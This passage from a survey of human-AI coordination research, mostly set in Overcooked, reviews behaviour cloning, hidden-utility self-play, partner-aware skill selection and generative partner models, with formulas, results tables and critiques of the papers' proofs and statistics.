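The version whose scores were closest to people's was the worst at matching their actions, because it almost never waited. Real players waited on roughly half of all steps, probably because the game runs too fast for them to do something useful on each one.

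The main experiments used the waiting-only version, which supplied 32,000 time steps of play across 40 kitchens. Earlier work had used about 24,000 for a single kitchen. A model cloned from this data in the ordinary way delivered no soup in any of five new kitchens. The models that started from good play delivered soups and scored much closer to the simulated human. Yet the prediction errors were almost the same: 1.60 for the ordinary model, 1.70 for the corrected expert and 1.61 for the version with only its last layer changed. The ordinary model's error was low because it predicted too many waits, so prediction error alone is a poor guide to whether a model can stand in for a person.

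Yang and colleagues then trained agents as best responses to each model. When paired with the simulated human, the agents trained on the corrected experts scored highest in almost all of the five kitchens, although some margins were slim. Self-play agents came next, ahead of agents trained with the ordinary cloned model. Self-play agents often forced their partner to change course, while agents trained on the corrected experts stayed out of the way.

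The simulated human's pauses were independent of each other, so these results apply more to slow partners than to partners with habits. Even the noise in goals would only occasionally send a cook to the wrong dispenser, without making the cook prefer it. In preliminary tests, the comparison between the method and its rivals came out similarly for all three simulated humans, but Yang and colleagues did not test the method with real people. The method also produces a single model of people in general, which does not change when a particular partner turns out to be unusual.

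### Choosing a skill to suit the partner

Some agents from 2026 try to recognise the partner's way of playing during the game. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) presents one with two levels. A manager chooses one of six "skills" (five in Forced Coordination), and a controller chooses moves based on the current state and the skill. Another part of the network decides when the manager should choose again. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries memory from step to step, and it trains with 16 partners of different styles and strengths.

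The agent never names the partner's habit. It has to learn which skill pays off after which pattern of play. If a person keeps going clockwise round Coordination Ring, for example, the manager should pick a skill whose moves fit clockwise traffic. The game's reward alone may not produce such skills, because all six can drift into the same behaviour. Ahmad and colleagues therefore add a training reward for keeping them distinct. For a state s reached while using some skill, this reward is the average, over other states s⁺ reached with the same skill, of

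exp(sim(s, s⁺)/c) / Σ exp(sim(s, s′)/c)

Here sim measures how alike the network's internal descriptions of two states are, c is a constant, and the sum covers states from all the skills. The reward is high when a skill leads to similar situations with different partners, and when those situations differ from the ones other skills lead to. This reward dominates early in training, and its weight then falls from 1 to 0.05.

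*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes a companion method that rewards distinct actions instead of distinct situations. The extra reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the controller's action probabilities under the chosen skill and their average over all skills. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the manager uses two skills equally often, and one goes clockwise 90% of the time while the other does so 10% of the time. The average is 50%, so the extra reward for each skill is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If both skills went clockwise equally often, the extra reward would be zero. The manager gets only the game's reward, so it has to learn which skill suits the partner's recent behaviour.

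Both papers compare their agents with HiPT, an earlier two-level agent. The table gives average scores with a behaviour-cloned partner and with people.

| Kitchen | HiPT, cloned partner | Skill discovery, cloned partner | Action disentanglement, cloned partner | HiPT, people | Skill discovery, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 93 | 150 | 149 | 80 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 66 | 113 | 124 | 136 | 198 |
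| Coordination Ring | 78 | 106 | 97 | 46 | 60 |
| Counter Circuit | 35 | 44 | 44 | 40 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 25 | 44 | 35 | 20 | 35 |

The skill-discovery trial recruited 25 people online, 19 of whom finished a session with each agent. Ahmad and colleagues describe the improvement over HiPT as 22% to 47%, but their average scores imply about 30% to 75%. The action-disentanglement paper reports 24 valid participants, yet its rounded average human scores match the skill-discovery paper's in all five kitchens, for both the new agent and HiPT. Two separate trials would be very unlikely to agree so exactly, so the papers should count as at most one piece of evidence until someone explains the match.

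Even taken at face value, the human scores do not isolate the effect of recognising habits, because HiPT also chooses among skills and differs in other ways. Ahmad and colleagues found more direct evidence in 80-second sessions in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, in which the human player deliberately varied their style. Similar patterns of human play consistently triggered the same skill. This suggests that the manager was responding to the partner, but the effect on the score is unknown without a comparison to a version that ignores the partner.

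### Predicting the partner's next step

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their agent follows a tree of if-then rules instead of a trained neural network. The first part of the tree predicts the partner's next action from what they are holding and what they last did. For instance, a partner who has just picked up an onion will probably put it in a pot. The second part chooses the agent's action using this prediction, the state of the pots and what the agent is holding. If a soup is ready and the partner seems about to deliver it, the agent can prepare onions for the next pot instead of going for the same soup.

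A language model, GPT-4o, writes the tree's rules. The tree then plays with a simulated partner, and the language model reads a record of the game and rewrites a rule that did harm. The new tree replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well. In one run in Cramped Room, the first tree sent the agent to fetch a dish while a pot still needed onions. Correcting this and two other rules helped raise the score from 160.0 to 186.7. After ten such rounds, the agent plays using the resulting tree, which is ordinary program code, so it can react quickly without consulting the language model.

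Twenty volunteers, nearly all new to Overcooked, played with three versions of the agent after at least five practice rounds. One version had no prediction. In another, the language model wrote prediction rules while designing the tree, but the agent's actions did not depend on the predictions. The full version, which acted on its predictions, had the highest average score in all five kitchens, and the version without prediction had the lowest. Most, but not all, of the full version's advantages were statistically significant. The trial included no agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it supports using predictions within this design but does not show that the tree is a better partner for people than those agents.

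With AI partners, the version that did not use its predictions beat the full tree in six of ten combinations of kitchen and role. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some AI partners' actions are harder to predict, in which case acting on the predictions can hurt performance.

The tree also uses only the partner's latest actions and does not accumulate evidence over a game, as Bayes' rule does. It therefore makes the same prediction for a cook who has carried ten onions the long way round as for one who has just done so for the first time. The tree can also learn habits specific to its practice partner. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks must pass items over a counter, a tree that had learned one partner's timing scored lower with partners who put down their onions and dishes at different times.

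## Partners who pursue their own preferences

A partner who scores poorly may be skillfully pursuing a preference that the task's reward leaves out. For example, a cook may fetch tomatoes on every trip when onions would score more, yet take the shortest path to them and fill the pot without wasting a step. Models of noise and habit would class the choice of tomatoes as a bad habit, because they treat any behavior that lowers the score as a mistake.

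Describing a partner's behaviour as a habit leads to different predictions than describing it as the pursuit of a goal. A habit applies only in the situations where the person formed it, while a goal also applies in new ones. A cook who wants tomato soup will probably walk round an agent that blocks the usual path, and look for another pot if the first is full. The two descriptions also call for different help. The agent should take over a job that its partner keeps failing at, but it gets in the way if it takes over from someone who is making the soup they want.

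### How training misses the tomato cook

Yu and colleagues trained an agent by fictitious co-play in the Distant Tomato kitchen, where onion soup earns more overall. This method first builds a pool of self-play partners at several skill levels, then trains the final agent with all of them. Every partner in the pool ended up cooking only onion soup. Partners in a larger pool would probably have done the same, because they would all have learned from the same reward.

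The final agent therefore learned to fetch onions whatever its partner did. When a partner had begun a tomato soup, the agent added onions, which made the soup worthless.

### A game with two rewards

Yu and colleagues' remedy, hidden-utility self-play, gives the simulated partner a reward of its own. The agent, with policy A, maximizes the task reward Rₜ. The partner, with policy H, maximizes a hidden reward R_w, which only the partner can see. Writing J(A, H | R) for the expected total of reward R, the two policies are in equilibrium if

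J(A, H | Rₜ) ≥ J(A′, H | Rₜ) for every other agent policy A′, and

J(A, H | R_w) ≥ J(A, H′ | R_w) for every other partner policy H′.

Ordinary self-play is the special case in which the two rewards are equal. When they differ, the game is no longer a common-payoff game, since the players may have different goals.

There are far too many possible hidden rewards to search, so Yu and colleagues consider only weighted sums of game events:

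R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ

Here φₖ records whether event k happens at the current step, and wₖ is how much the partner likes or dislikes it. The program draws each weight at random from a short list. These are the lists for Distant Tomato:

| Event | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| Taking an onion from the dispenser | −5, 0, 5 |
| Taking a tomato from the dispenser | 0, 10, 20 |
| Taking a dish from the dispenser | 0, 10 |
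| Picking up a soup | −5, 0, 5 |
| Putting an onion in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Putting a tomato in a pot | −10, 0, 10 |
| Adding an ingredient that leaves a paying soup possible | −10, 0, 10 |
| Adding an ingredient that keeps the pot's best possible reward | −10, 0, 10 |
| Adding an ingredient that ruins a soup | 0, 10 |
| Delivering a soup | −10, 0 |
| The game's own points for an order | 0, 1 |

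The lists allow 34,992 combinations, but they favor some preferences over others. On average, two thirds of the sampled cooks enjoy picking up tomatoes, and none dislike it. Half don't care about the game's points, and half enjoy ruining soup.

### From random weights to a trained agent

For each kitchen, Yu and colleagues drew 36 sets of weights. They trained a biased cook for each set, together with a partner who wanted the game's points, until the pair was roughly in equilibrium. Many of the resulting cooks were near-duplicates, because different weights can lead to the same behaviour. To choose a varied half, the program counted how often each event occurred in each cook's games and measured the difference between cooks i and j as

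d(i, j) = Σ cₖ |Nₖ(i) − Nₖ(j)|

Nₖ(i) is the average count of event k for cook i, and cₖ is 1 divided by the largest such count for any cook, which stops frequent events from dominating. The greedy selection starts with a random cook and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the total difference within the chosen set.

Suppose one cook takes 30 onions a game, a second takes 27 onions, and a third takes 24 tomatoes. The first two differ by 3/30 = 0.1. The first and third differ by 2, which is 1 for onions plus 1 for tomatoes. If the program starts with the first cook, it adds the third next. But two cooks who each take 30 onions differ by 0 even if one always walks clockwise and the other anticlockwise, so the filter treats them as copies although they need different partners.

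Yu and colleagues combined the 18 chosen cooks with 18 ordinary ones, which they had trained to score points in the game, with a bonus for variety among them (a maximum-entropy population). The final agent then played with random partners from these 36 cooks. It had a memory of the game so far, so it could infer its current partner's preferences.

The final agent maximizes the game's points, not its partner's hidden reward. It helps a cook who prefers tomatoes because finishing the tomato soup scores 20 points. With a cook who likes covering the counters with onions, it learns to score points despite the onions. With one who enjoys ruining soup, it has a strong incentive to get to the pot first. The method therefore teaches an agent to account for other people's preferences, but to serve them only when doing so also earns points.

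### What the lemma proves

Yu and colleagues justify the approach with their lemma that any fixed partner policy H is part of an equilibrium under some hidden reward. As stated, the lemma can be proved with a hidden reward that is zero everywhere. The partner then earns nothing whatever they do, so every policy, including H, is a best response, and H is in equilibrium with any agent that responds to it optimally. But this reward fits the tomato cook, the onion cook and someone who stands in a corner all game equally well. It would also be useless for training, since self-play with a reward of zero could produce any partner.

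The proof in the paper's appendix is of a different and more informative statement. It adds an entropy bonus to each player's objective, α times the entropy of that player's choices. A reward of zero no longer works, because a partner who earns only the bonus will act uniformly at random. The best policy for a given reward now follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/α, and the proof runs that formula backwards to get from a policy to a reward. The construction leaves one number free for each state. With a convenient choice of those numbers, the reward for action h in state s simplifies to

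R_w(s, h) = α ln H(h | s)

Suppose the partner instead plays a policy H′. In each state, the expected reward plus the entropy bonus equals −α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of H′ from H. This sum is zero where the policies agree and negative elsewhere, so H is an optimal policy for the partner.

If α is 1 and a cook at some point goes for tomatoes 90% of the time and onions 10%, the rewards are −0.11 and −2.30. These rewards contain the same information as the percentages, so a "preference" of this kind only restates what the cook does.

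The proof also has a gap. It covers only partners who take every action with nonzero probability in every state, because the appendix assumes bounded rewards and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This excludes a cook who never touches an onion, for example. The gap is easy to fix, because a policy that gives each missing action a tiny probability can approximate the original as closely as needed.

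A theorem built on the lemma guarantees that some distribution of hidden rewards would train an agent to do almost as well with real people as any agent could. The proof rounds every human policy to the nearest point on a fine grid, assigns each grid point its own hidden reward, and weights the rewards by how common the policies are among people. A designer would therefore have to know how people play before choosing the distribution, which is a bigger practical problem than the lemma's. The grid is also enormous. With six actions, rewards of up to 20 and a discount factor of 0.99, the proof's bound requires 4.8 million steps between a probability of zero and one to get within one point of the best possible result.

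The list of events is therefore the useful assumption. Eleven weights cannot reproduce every possible policy, so by choosing the events, the designer assumes that people care about fetching, potting and serving particular things. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that some assumption of this kind has to come from outside the observed behaviour. The list does not cover a cook who likes to walk clockwise or who wants the agent to keep its distance.

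Other assumptions could help distinguish a partner's mistakes from their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to get what they want, and an observer who revises its estimate of the person's reward after each action. The observer cannot determine the exact reward, as in all inference of this type. But if practice reduces a cook's mistakes without changing their tastes, their tenth trip to the tomatoes is better evidence of a taste for tomatoes than their first.

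### Scores with simulated partners

Yu and colleagues scripted simple partners with strong preferences and kept these partners out of training. The table gives average scores for hidden-utility self-play and three other methods: fictitious co-play, a maximum-entropy population, and trajectory diversity, which rewards the agents in a pool for playing games that unfold differently.

| Kitchen and scripted partner | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory diversity | Hidden utility |
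|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant Tomato, only pots tomatoes | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Distant Tomato, pots tomatoes and delivers | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
| Many Orders, only pots tomatoes | 282.6 | 225.8 | 259.2 | 317.8 |
| Many Orders, pots tomatoes and delivers | 329.1 | 328.1 | 295.7 | 324.5 |
| Counter Circuit, puts onions on counters | 63.7 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 107.5 |
| Counter Circuit, puts dishes on counters | 57.0 | 53.0 | 57.2 | 78.5 |

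In the first row, the partner never delivers soup, so the agent has to make soup from the tomatoes and deliver it. The hidden-utility agent delivered about 14 soups a game, and the other agents delivered about one. When the partner also delivered soup, the other agents closed most of the gap.

The first gap is partly due to extra rewards. In Distant Tomato, the final stage of training gave 10 points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and the partner was not already carrying one. It gave another 5 for adding a tomato where it did no harm, and deducted 15 for putting one in an empty pot. These bonuses shrank to zero by the end of training in the other kitchens, but only to half in this one. All four methods apparently used them, but the other methods' training partners cooked onions, so their agents would rarely have had a tomato soup to finish. The comparison still shows the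 value of the biased pool, but its 277.9 came from training with these extra rewards as well as the game's points.

The scripts also gave the method an advantage, because potting tomatoes is one of the events that the random weights reward directly. The tests therefore provide little evidence about preferences that the designers did not think of, even though the scripts differed more from the training cooks, by event counts, than those cooks did from one another.

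The advantage nearly disappeared with behaviour-cloned partners. In Asymmetric Advantages, the hidden-utility agent scored 300.3 from one position and 217.1 from the other, against 291.7 and 203.8 for the best rival in each. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, it matched the maximum-entropy agent or scored slightly lower. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the cloned partners, which reproduce only a narrow range of human play. The clones were also available only for kitchens with onions and no tomatoes, so they could not act on a preference for tomatoes.

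In two further tests with the clones, changing the make-up of the pool lowered the scores. Removing the ordinary cooks reduced the average score in Counter Circuit from 107 to 97. Keeping all 36 biased cooks reduced it to 84, and reduced the score in Coordination Ring from 160 to 139. Yu and colleagues attribute the second result to duplicates among the biased cooks, but keeping all 36 also cut the ordinary cooks' share of the pool from a half to a third, which may explain part of the loss.

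### Sixty people in five kitchens

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers, 12 for each kitchen. Over 90% had never played Overcooked. Each volunteer first played freely with all four agents and ranked them by how helpful they were, then played 24 games aiming for the highest score. The agents paused for seven steps before each move, because people in earlier trials disliked agents that moved so fast that the human had little to do.

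In free play, people preferred the hidden-utility agent in every kitchen except Coordination Ring, where the maximum-entropy agent ranked higher. With 12 people per kitchen these margins are rough, since one person swapping two agents moves the gap between them by 17 percentage points. The scores from the second stage, averaged over the two starting positions, were less one-sided:

| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | Maximum entropy | Trajectory diversity | Hidden utility |
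|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

(For one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the paper gives the same average and the same spread for trajectory diversity and hidden utility, which may be a copying error.)

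In Distant Tomato, the kitchen that motivated the method, the hidden-utility agent had the lowest average score, though scores varied so much between games that the ranking could be due to chance. The agent still behaved as intended. It added a tomato to a part-filled tomato pot 1.41 times a game, which no other agent did, and it put the wrong ingredient in such a pot 0.21 times a game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others.

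People who cooked onions scored about as well with this agent (340) as with the other agents (325 to 344). Its lower overall average may therefore come from games in which people made tomato soup, which takes longer, because this agent let them do so and the others didn't. If so, the lower average reflects the agent's success in helping people do what they preferred. Yu and colleagues regard people's rankings of the agents as a more basic measure than score, since a partner with other goals may not be trying to score points.

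### Preferences or just variety?

The hidden-utility agent's largest gain with people came in Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots that accepts onion soup, tomato soup, and a soup of one onion and two tomatoes. The agent scored 382.5, against 317 to 324 for the other agents. It collected 5.64 soups a game from the middle pot, while the others collected 1.33 to 2.03 and tended to stay with the pot in front of them.

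Using a neglected pot has no obvious connection with a cook's preferences. The same is true of the gain in Counter Circuit, where the agent passed more onions across the counter. One likely reason is that a cook who likes taking onions but dislikes potting them has to put each one down before taking the next. The agent therefore trained in many games with onions on counters, and it learned to use them.

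This fits the broader diagnosis in *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), which attributes most failures with new partners in the original game to poor state coverage, meaning that the agent meets situations it never saw in training. It gives harder coordination problems a smaller role. Training with biased cooks would improve coverage even if no real person shared their tastes. One could test whether coverage explains the benefit by starting an ordinary agent's training games from the same unusual situations, without the biased cooks.

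Coordination Ring is a useful check because the main difficulty there is choosing which way round to walk, and the event list doesn't include direction. The method was also unremarkable in this kitchen in other groups' trials with people. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) ranked it third of five methods there but first in Counter Circuit. In *CooT*'s trial, 36 people played in Coordination Ring with four agents, and the hidden-utility agent had the lowest average score, 40.5, below even a simple imitation agent's 51.0.

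The best agent in that trial scored 63.5 and had learned from the same kind of biased cooks. It is a transformer that reads its last five games with the current partner and predicts what an agent trained specially for that partner would do. A good pool of preferences may therefore be wasted if the agent has to recognize its partner within a single game. In simulation, the transformer took six games to recover its usual score after a partner who hated standing still was replaced by one who liked it.

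### Where the preferences come from

Yu and colleagues name two main limits of their method. Someone who knows the game has to choose the events, and building the pool takes a lot of computation. Each kitchen needs 36 trained pairs, half of which the filter discards, before the final agent trains for 100 million steps.

Later work has mostly kept the hand-made lists. Wang and colleagues exclude saboteurs, such as the cooks who only want to ruin soup, by adding the game's own reward to every partner's preferences and limiting how many preferences each can have. However, a novice who does not know the rules can look much like a saboteur. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) uses the same formula for 12 partners with preferences about logistics, cooking and ingredients. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of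 Partner* (2026), simulated cooks gain 20 points or lose 30 for events such as washing plates, with at most three preferences each.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) comes closer to learning the preferences. A neural network compresses recorded play into short lists of numbers, and a clustering program sorts these lists into types of partner. During a game, the agent uses each type to predict the partner's next action and gives less weight to types whose predictions are poor. After each step, it also redistributes a small share of the weight across all types, in case the partner changes their mind.

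That last step lets the agent revise its estimate much faster. Suppose each trip to the tomatoes multiplies the odds that the partner is a tomato cook rather than an onion cook by nine, and each trip to the onions divides them by nine. After ten tomato trips, plain Bayesian updating would need ten onion trips to return to even odds. If the agent also redistributes 5% of the weight equally between the two types after every trip, two onion trips are enough to put the onion cook ahead.

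The agent did better than earlier methods with both simulated partners and people. But the recorded play came from simulated cooks with nine preferences that the designers set by hand, so the network learned to organize those preferences and had no data on what people want.

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the list of play styles. The model describes many styles, such as a cook who concentrates on getting onions into pots, and then selects the most realistic and specific. A second step turns each description into a short program that plays the game, and the model revises the program after seeing it play. An earlier method had a language model write a reward for each style and trained a cook on it, but a trained cook can find ways to collect the reward without behaving as described. In recordings of play judged by a model, the programs matched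 their descriptions 66% of the time, compared with 43% for the reward-trained cooks.

Agents trained with these programs had the highest average scores with unfamiliar scripted partners in four games, although in Overcooked their lead over the next-best method was within the variation between runs. Teiletche and colleagues did not compare these agents with hidden-utility self-play and have not tested them with people. Recorded human play can also show how many real players behave in a given way, which the plausible cooks generated by the language model do not.

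## Partner models learned from recorded human play

A designer who has recordings of people playing can fit a partner model to them, without first deciding how people err or what they want. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of a policy that predicts what recorded people did. A neural network receives a description of the game's state and outputs a probability for each action. Training adjusts the network to maximise

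Σ log H(hₜ | sₜ)

where H(hₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gave to the action hₜ that the person took in state sₜ, and the sum runs over all the recorded steps. If people in some state fetched an onion 70% of the time and stood still 30% of the time, the model does best by outputting those percentages. It therefore picks up pauses and detours along with good moves, and the designer needs no theory of where they come from.

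### Making the partner part of the kitchen

After cloning, the model stays fixed, so its choices are just one more source of chance in the agent's environment. Let T(s′ | s, a, h) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a and the partner takes action h. For the agent, the game then follows

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ H(h | s) T(s′ | s, a, h)

where the sum runs over the partner's possible actions. Suppose the agent wants to step onto a tile, and the cloned partner tries to step onto the same tile 30% of the time, in which case neither moves. The agent's step then fails 30% of the time, and the agent can learn whether a detour would be quicker. Because only one player is learning, ordinary reinforcement learning can look for a best response to the clone.

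Carroll and colleagues found that agents trained from the start with a competent clone often never learned to play well, because they could free-ride, collecting the shared reward while the clone did the work. In four of the five standard Overcooked kitchens, the researchers therefore began with self-play, where the agent's partner is a copy of itself, and gradually replaced that copy with the clone. The fifth kitchen, Forced Coordination, didn't need this because neither cook can score there without working.

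### The first experiments in Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They dropped games that ended early or scored below roughly what one person could have scored alone. This left 12 to 17 games per kitchen, typically 16, each lasting about 1,200 steps. Dropping the low-scoring games removed the weakest pairs, so the clones learned from people who were at least moderately competent.

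The researchers randomly split each kitchen's games into two halves and used behavior cloning to train a separate model on each. The agent trained with one model and was tested with the other, which stood in for a human. Because they had so little data, the researchers gave the models 64 hand-chosen numbers, including the positions of the nearest onion, dish and pot relative to the player, instead of the full state of the kitchen.

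The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other. A model without memory is prone to this because a failed step leaves the state unchanged, and the same state produces the same prediction. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. In three kitchens, most clones paired with themselves then scored about as well as an average person did, but they did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

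An agent might score badly with the proxy because the proxy plays badly or because the agent is unprepared for it. To separate these causes, Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent with the proxy itself, which shows roughly how much any agent could score with that partner. Self-play agents scored far below the gold standard, so the proxy's mistakes explained only part of their low scores. They struggled to match even the training clone's score with the same proxy. The best response to the training clone scored higher than the self-play agents and came closer to the gold standard. This is an easy test, though, since the training clone and the proxy were made by the same method from the play of the same group of people.

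In the user study, sixty people each played all five kitchens with one of three agents: one trained through self-play, one trained as the best response to the clone, or one produced by population-based training. In population-based training, three agents trained with one another, and altered copies of the best replaced the worst. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, found that scores differed significantly by agent (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The clone-trained agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01).

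These results exclude 41 games. Some were incomplete, and in many of the rest the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would break it. When Carroll and colleagues analysed all the data, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06), while the advantage over population-based training remained. For the overall comparison they report F(2,250) = 4.10 and p < .01, but that F corresponds to a p of about .018. The case for the clone-trained agent is therefore weaker when the data include uncooperative partners, some of whom an agent meant for the public will meet.

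### Using both pots and giving way

In Asymmetric Advantages, agents trained with the clone used both pots, depending on the situation. Self-play agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom one instead, the self-play agent waited at the top pot, where nobody was making soup.

In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if their partner would go around the ring in a particular direction for each part of the task. When a person went the other way, the agent kept colliding with them until the person gave up. The clone-trained agent kept to the shorter path when carrying a dish to a finished soup, even if a person was in the way, but tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions. Carroll and colleagues report these as informal observations and did not measure how much each change in behavior added to the score.

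### Was it only the randomness?

The clone also behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that trains with it meets a wider range of situations. This may explain the whole benefit, in which case any erratic partner would have worked as well.

Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely. They point out that population-based training is supposed to make agents more robust, yet it failed in much the same way as self-play. This is weak evidence, because three agents that train together can easily settle on the same conventions. Their experiment with a planning program is more informative. The program recalculated the best joint plan after every move, so unfamiliar situations were not a problem for it, but it still did badly with the proxy. Much of the trouble was that its plans relied on the partner moving optimally, while people are much slower. A planner given the exact model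 of the proxy did far better. However, planning was feasible in only two kitchens, and a planner that used the training clone as its model often got stuck in loops with the proxy.

In Laidlaw and Dragan's simulated tests, a Boltzmann partner was a worse training partner than a clone, which also suggests that randomness alone is not enough. But their varied, self-consistent partners did nearly as well as the clone, so human recordings may not be essential. A direct test with real people would compare the clone with a self-play partner that makes random moves equally often.

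### Exploiting the model's mistakes

Training an agent to get the highest score with a partner model encourages it to exploit the model's errors. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (Lockhart, Burch and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example from Ginsberg, who developed an earlier bridge program. Suppose the program's model of the other players predicts a foolish response to seven diamonds, a very rare bid. A player who copied the model would seldom run into this error. But a program that searches for the bid with the best predicted result will bid seven diamonds often, because the model predicts a blunder that real players won't make.

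Lockhart and colleagues encountered this problem with a clone of WBridge5, a strong program designed to bid like a human. The clone predicted 93.9% of WBridge5's bids correctly, but when they used it for the opponents, their agent learned to do well against the clone and not against WBridge5. They solved this by using the agent's own latest policy for the opponents, so that training could remove any weakness the agent had begun to exploit.

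The clone remained the agent's partner during training because bridge partners need to understand each other's bids. When paired with WBridge5, the agent scored 0.48 international match points (the unit bridge players use to compare results) per deal more than a second copy of WBridge5 would have, compared with 0.12 for an agent trained to partner itself. When each agent partnered its own copy against WBridge5, the self-partnered agent did better, scoring 0.85 to the clone-trained agent's 0.56. A flawed clone can therefore still teach an agent its partner's conventions.

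A clone trained on recordings of people playing with each other also can't show how a person would adapt to the agent. The clone-trained agent's advantage over self-play agents was smaller in the user study than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this was because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The clone-trained agent had never trained with a partner that learned, so it could not use people's ability to adapt.

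### Too little data to trust the model

In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Interacting with Humans*, Shapira and Azaria (2022) studied games where the two players have different payoffs. They found that a small dataset did not produce an accurate model of people, and that an agent trained with such a model to maximise its own payoff did poorly. In *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented*, Azaria notes that designers often assume people's goals are identical or opposite to the agent's, and so don't model what people want or how they adapt.

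Shapira and Azaria's remedy was to have the agent maximise a weighted sum of both payoffs:

w × (agent's payoff) + (1 − w) × (person's payoff)

The agent's final aim is still selfish. People will probably depart from the model in ways that benefit themselves, so a plan that also benefits them should be less vulnerable to surprises. People may also cooperate more with an agent that considers their interests.

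To choose w, Shapira and Azaria use the model's accuracy at predicting single actions, μ, and the correlation between the two players' total payoffs, ρ. They assume that the more selfishly the agent acts, the less accurate the model becomes, until it has lost half its accuracy at w = 1. On a scale where 0 is a poor result for the agent and 1 is the best possible, the expected result is

v = w(1 − w/2)μ + (1 − w)ρ

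Setting the slope of v with respect to w to zero gives w = 1 − ρ/μ. With μ = 0.8 and ρ = 0.4, for example, the agent should weigh both payoffs equally. It can then expect 0.5, compared with 0.4 if it considers only its own payoff. The best w depends heavily on how much accuracy the model is assumed to lose. If a fully selfish agent made the model useless instead of half as accurate, the best w would be 0.25.

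Shapira and Azaria tested the idea in two games, recruiting 470 people for one and 412 for variations of the other. In the first, two vehicles meet on a single-track road and one has to pull aside. Each player loses 100 points in a collision, gains 30 for arriving, and loses 1 for every step of delay. In the second, two players clean up five pieces of dirt. A player loses 5 points for moving and 1 for staying put, but both receive 100 once everything is clean, so each is tempted to leave the work to the other. They report that in both games, the agent using their formula earned significantly more for itself than agents that ignored the person's payoff.

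This remedy doesn't help in a common-payoff game, where changing w has no effect. It could help when the partner has a hidden reward, but the agent would need an estimate of that reward. Small datasets are a problem in both kinds of game.

### Generating partners with different styles

An ordinary clone combines everyone's play into a single policy, so it has no personal habits. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model that can produce many different partners. As in Laidlaw and Dragan's method, each partner corresponds to a list of numbers, z, called a latent variable because nobody observes it directly. Here the list has only 16 numbers, which can reflect things like strategy, skill or speed.

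The model has two parts. An encoder reads a recorded game and estimates the player's z. A decoder uses z and the player's past actions to predict the next action. Training maximises

E[ Σ log p(aₜ | z, past) ] − c × KL(q(z | game) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term rewards accurate predictions, with z drawn from the encoder's estimate, q. The second term, weighted by c, penalizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and a standard normal distribution, N(0, I). The penalty keeps the styles close together, so that a new z drawn from the normal distribution is likely to give a plausible partner, possibly one whose style falls between two recorded ones.

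To train an agent, the program draws a new z for each game and uses the decoder as the partner. The agent has a memory but doesn't see z, so it has to learn from the play how to respond to different styles. In preliminary tests, giving the agent z made it learn faster at first, but its scores later fell.

The recordings can come from people, simulated agents or both. Liang and colleagues first trained a model on 100,000 games between simulated agents, then adapted it using a small set of human games. They continued training the decoder on the human games. They also encoded those games, averaged the resulting values of z, and drew new partners from a normal distribution centred on that average. This moves the sampling towards human styles, but the average may not represent anyone. If half the people have a z of −2 on some dimension and half have +2, the new distribution is centred on 0 on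 that dimension, as it was before.

Eighty people then played one-minute games with nine agents in Counter Circuit and a new version of it, Multi-strategy Counter, which adds tomatoes. The table compares agents trained directly with each kind of partner to agents trained with partners from the generative model. The CoMeDi method builds simulated partners whose conventions work badly together.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generated | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, generated |
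|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum-entropy population, steered by human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

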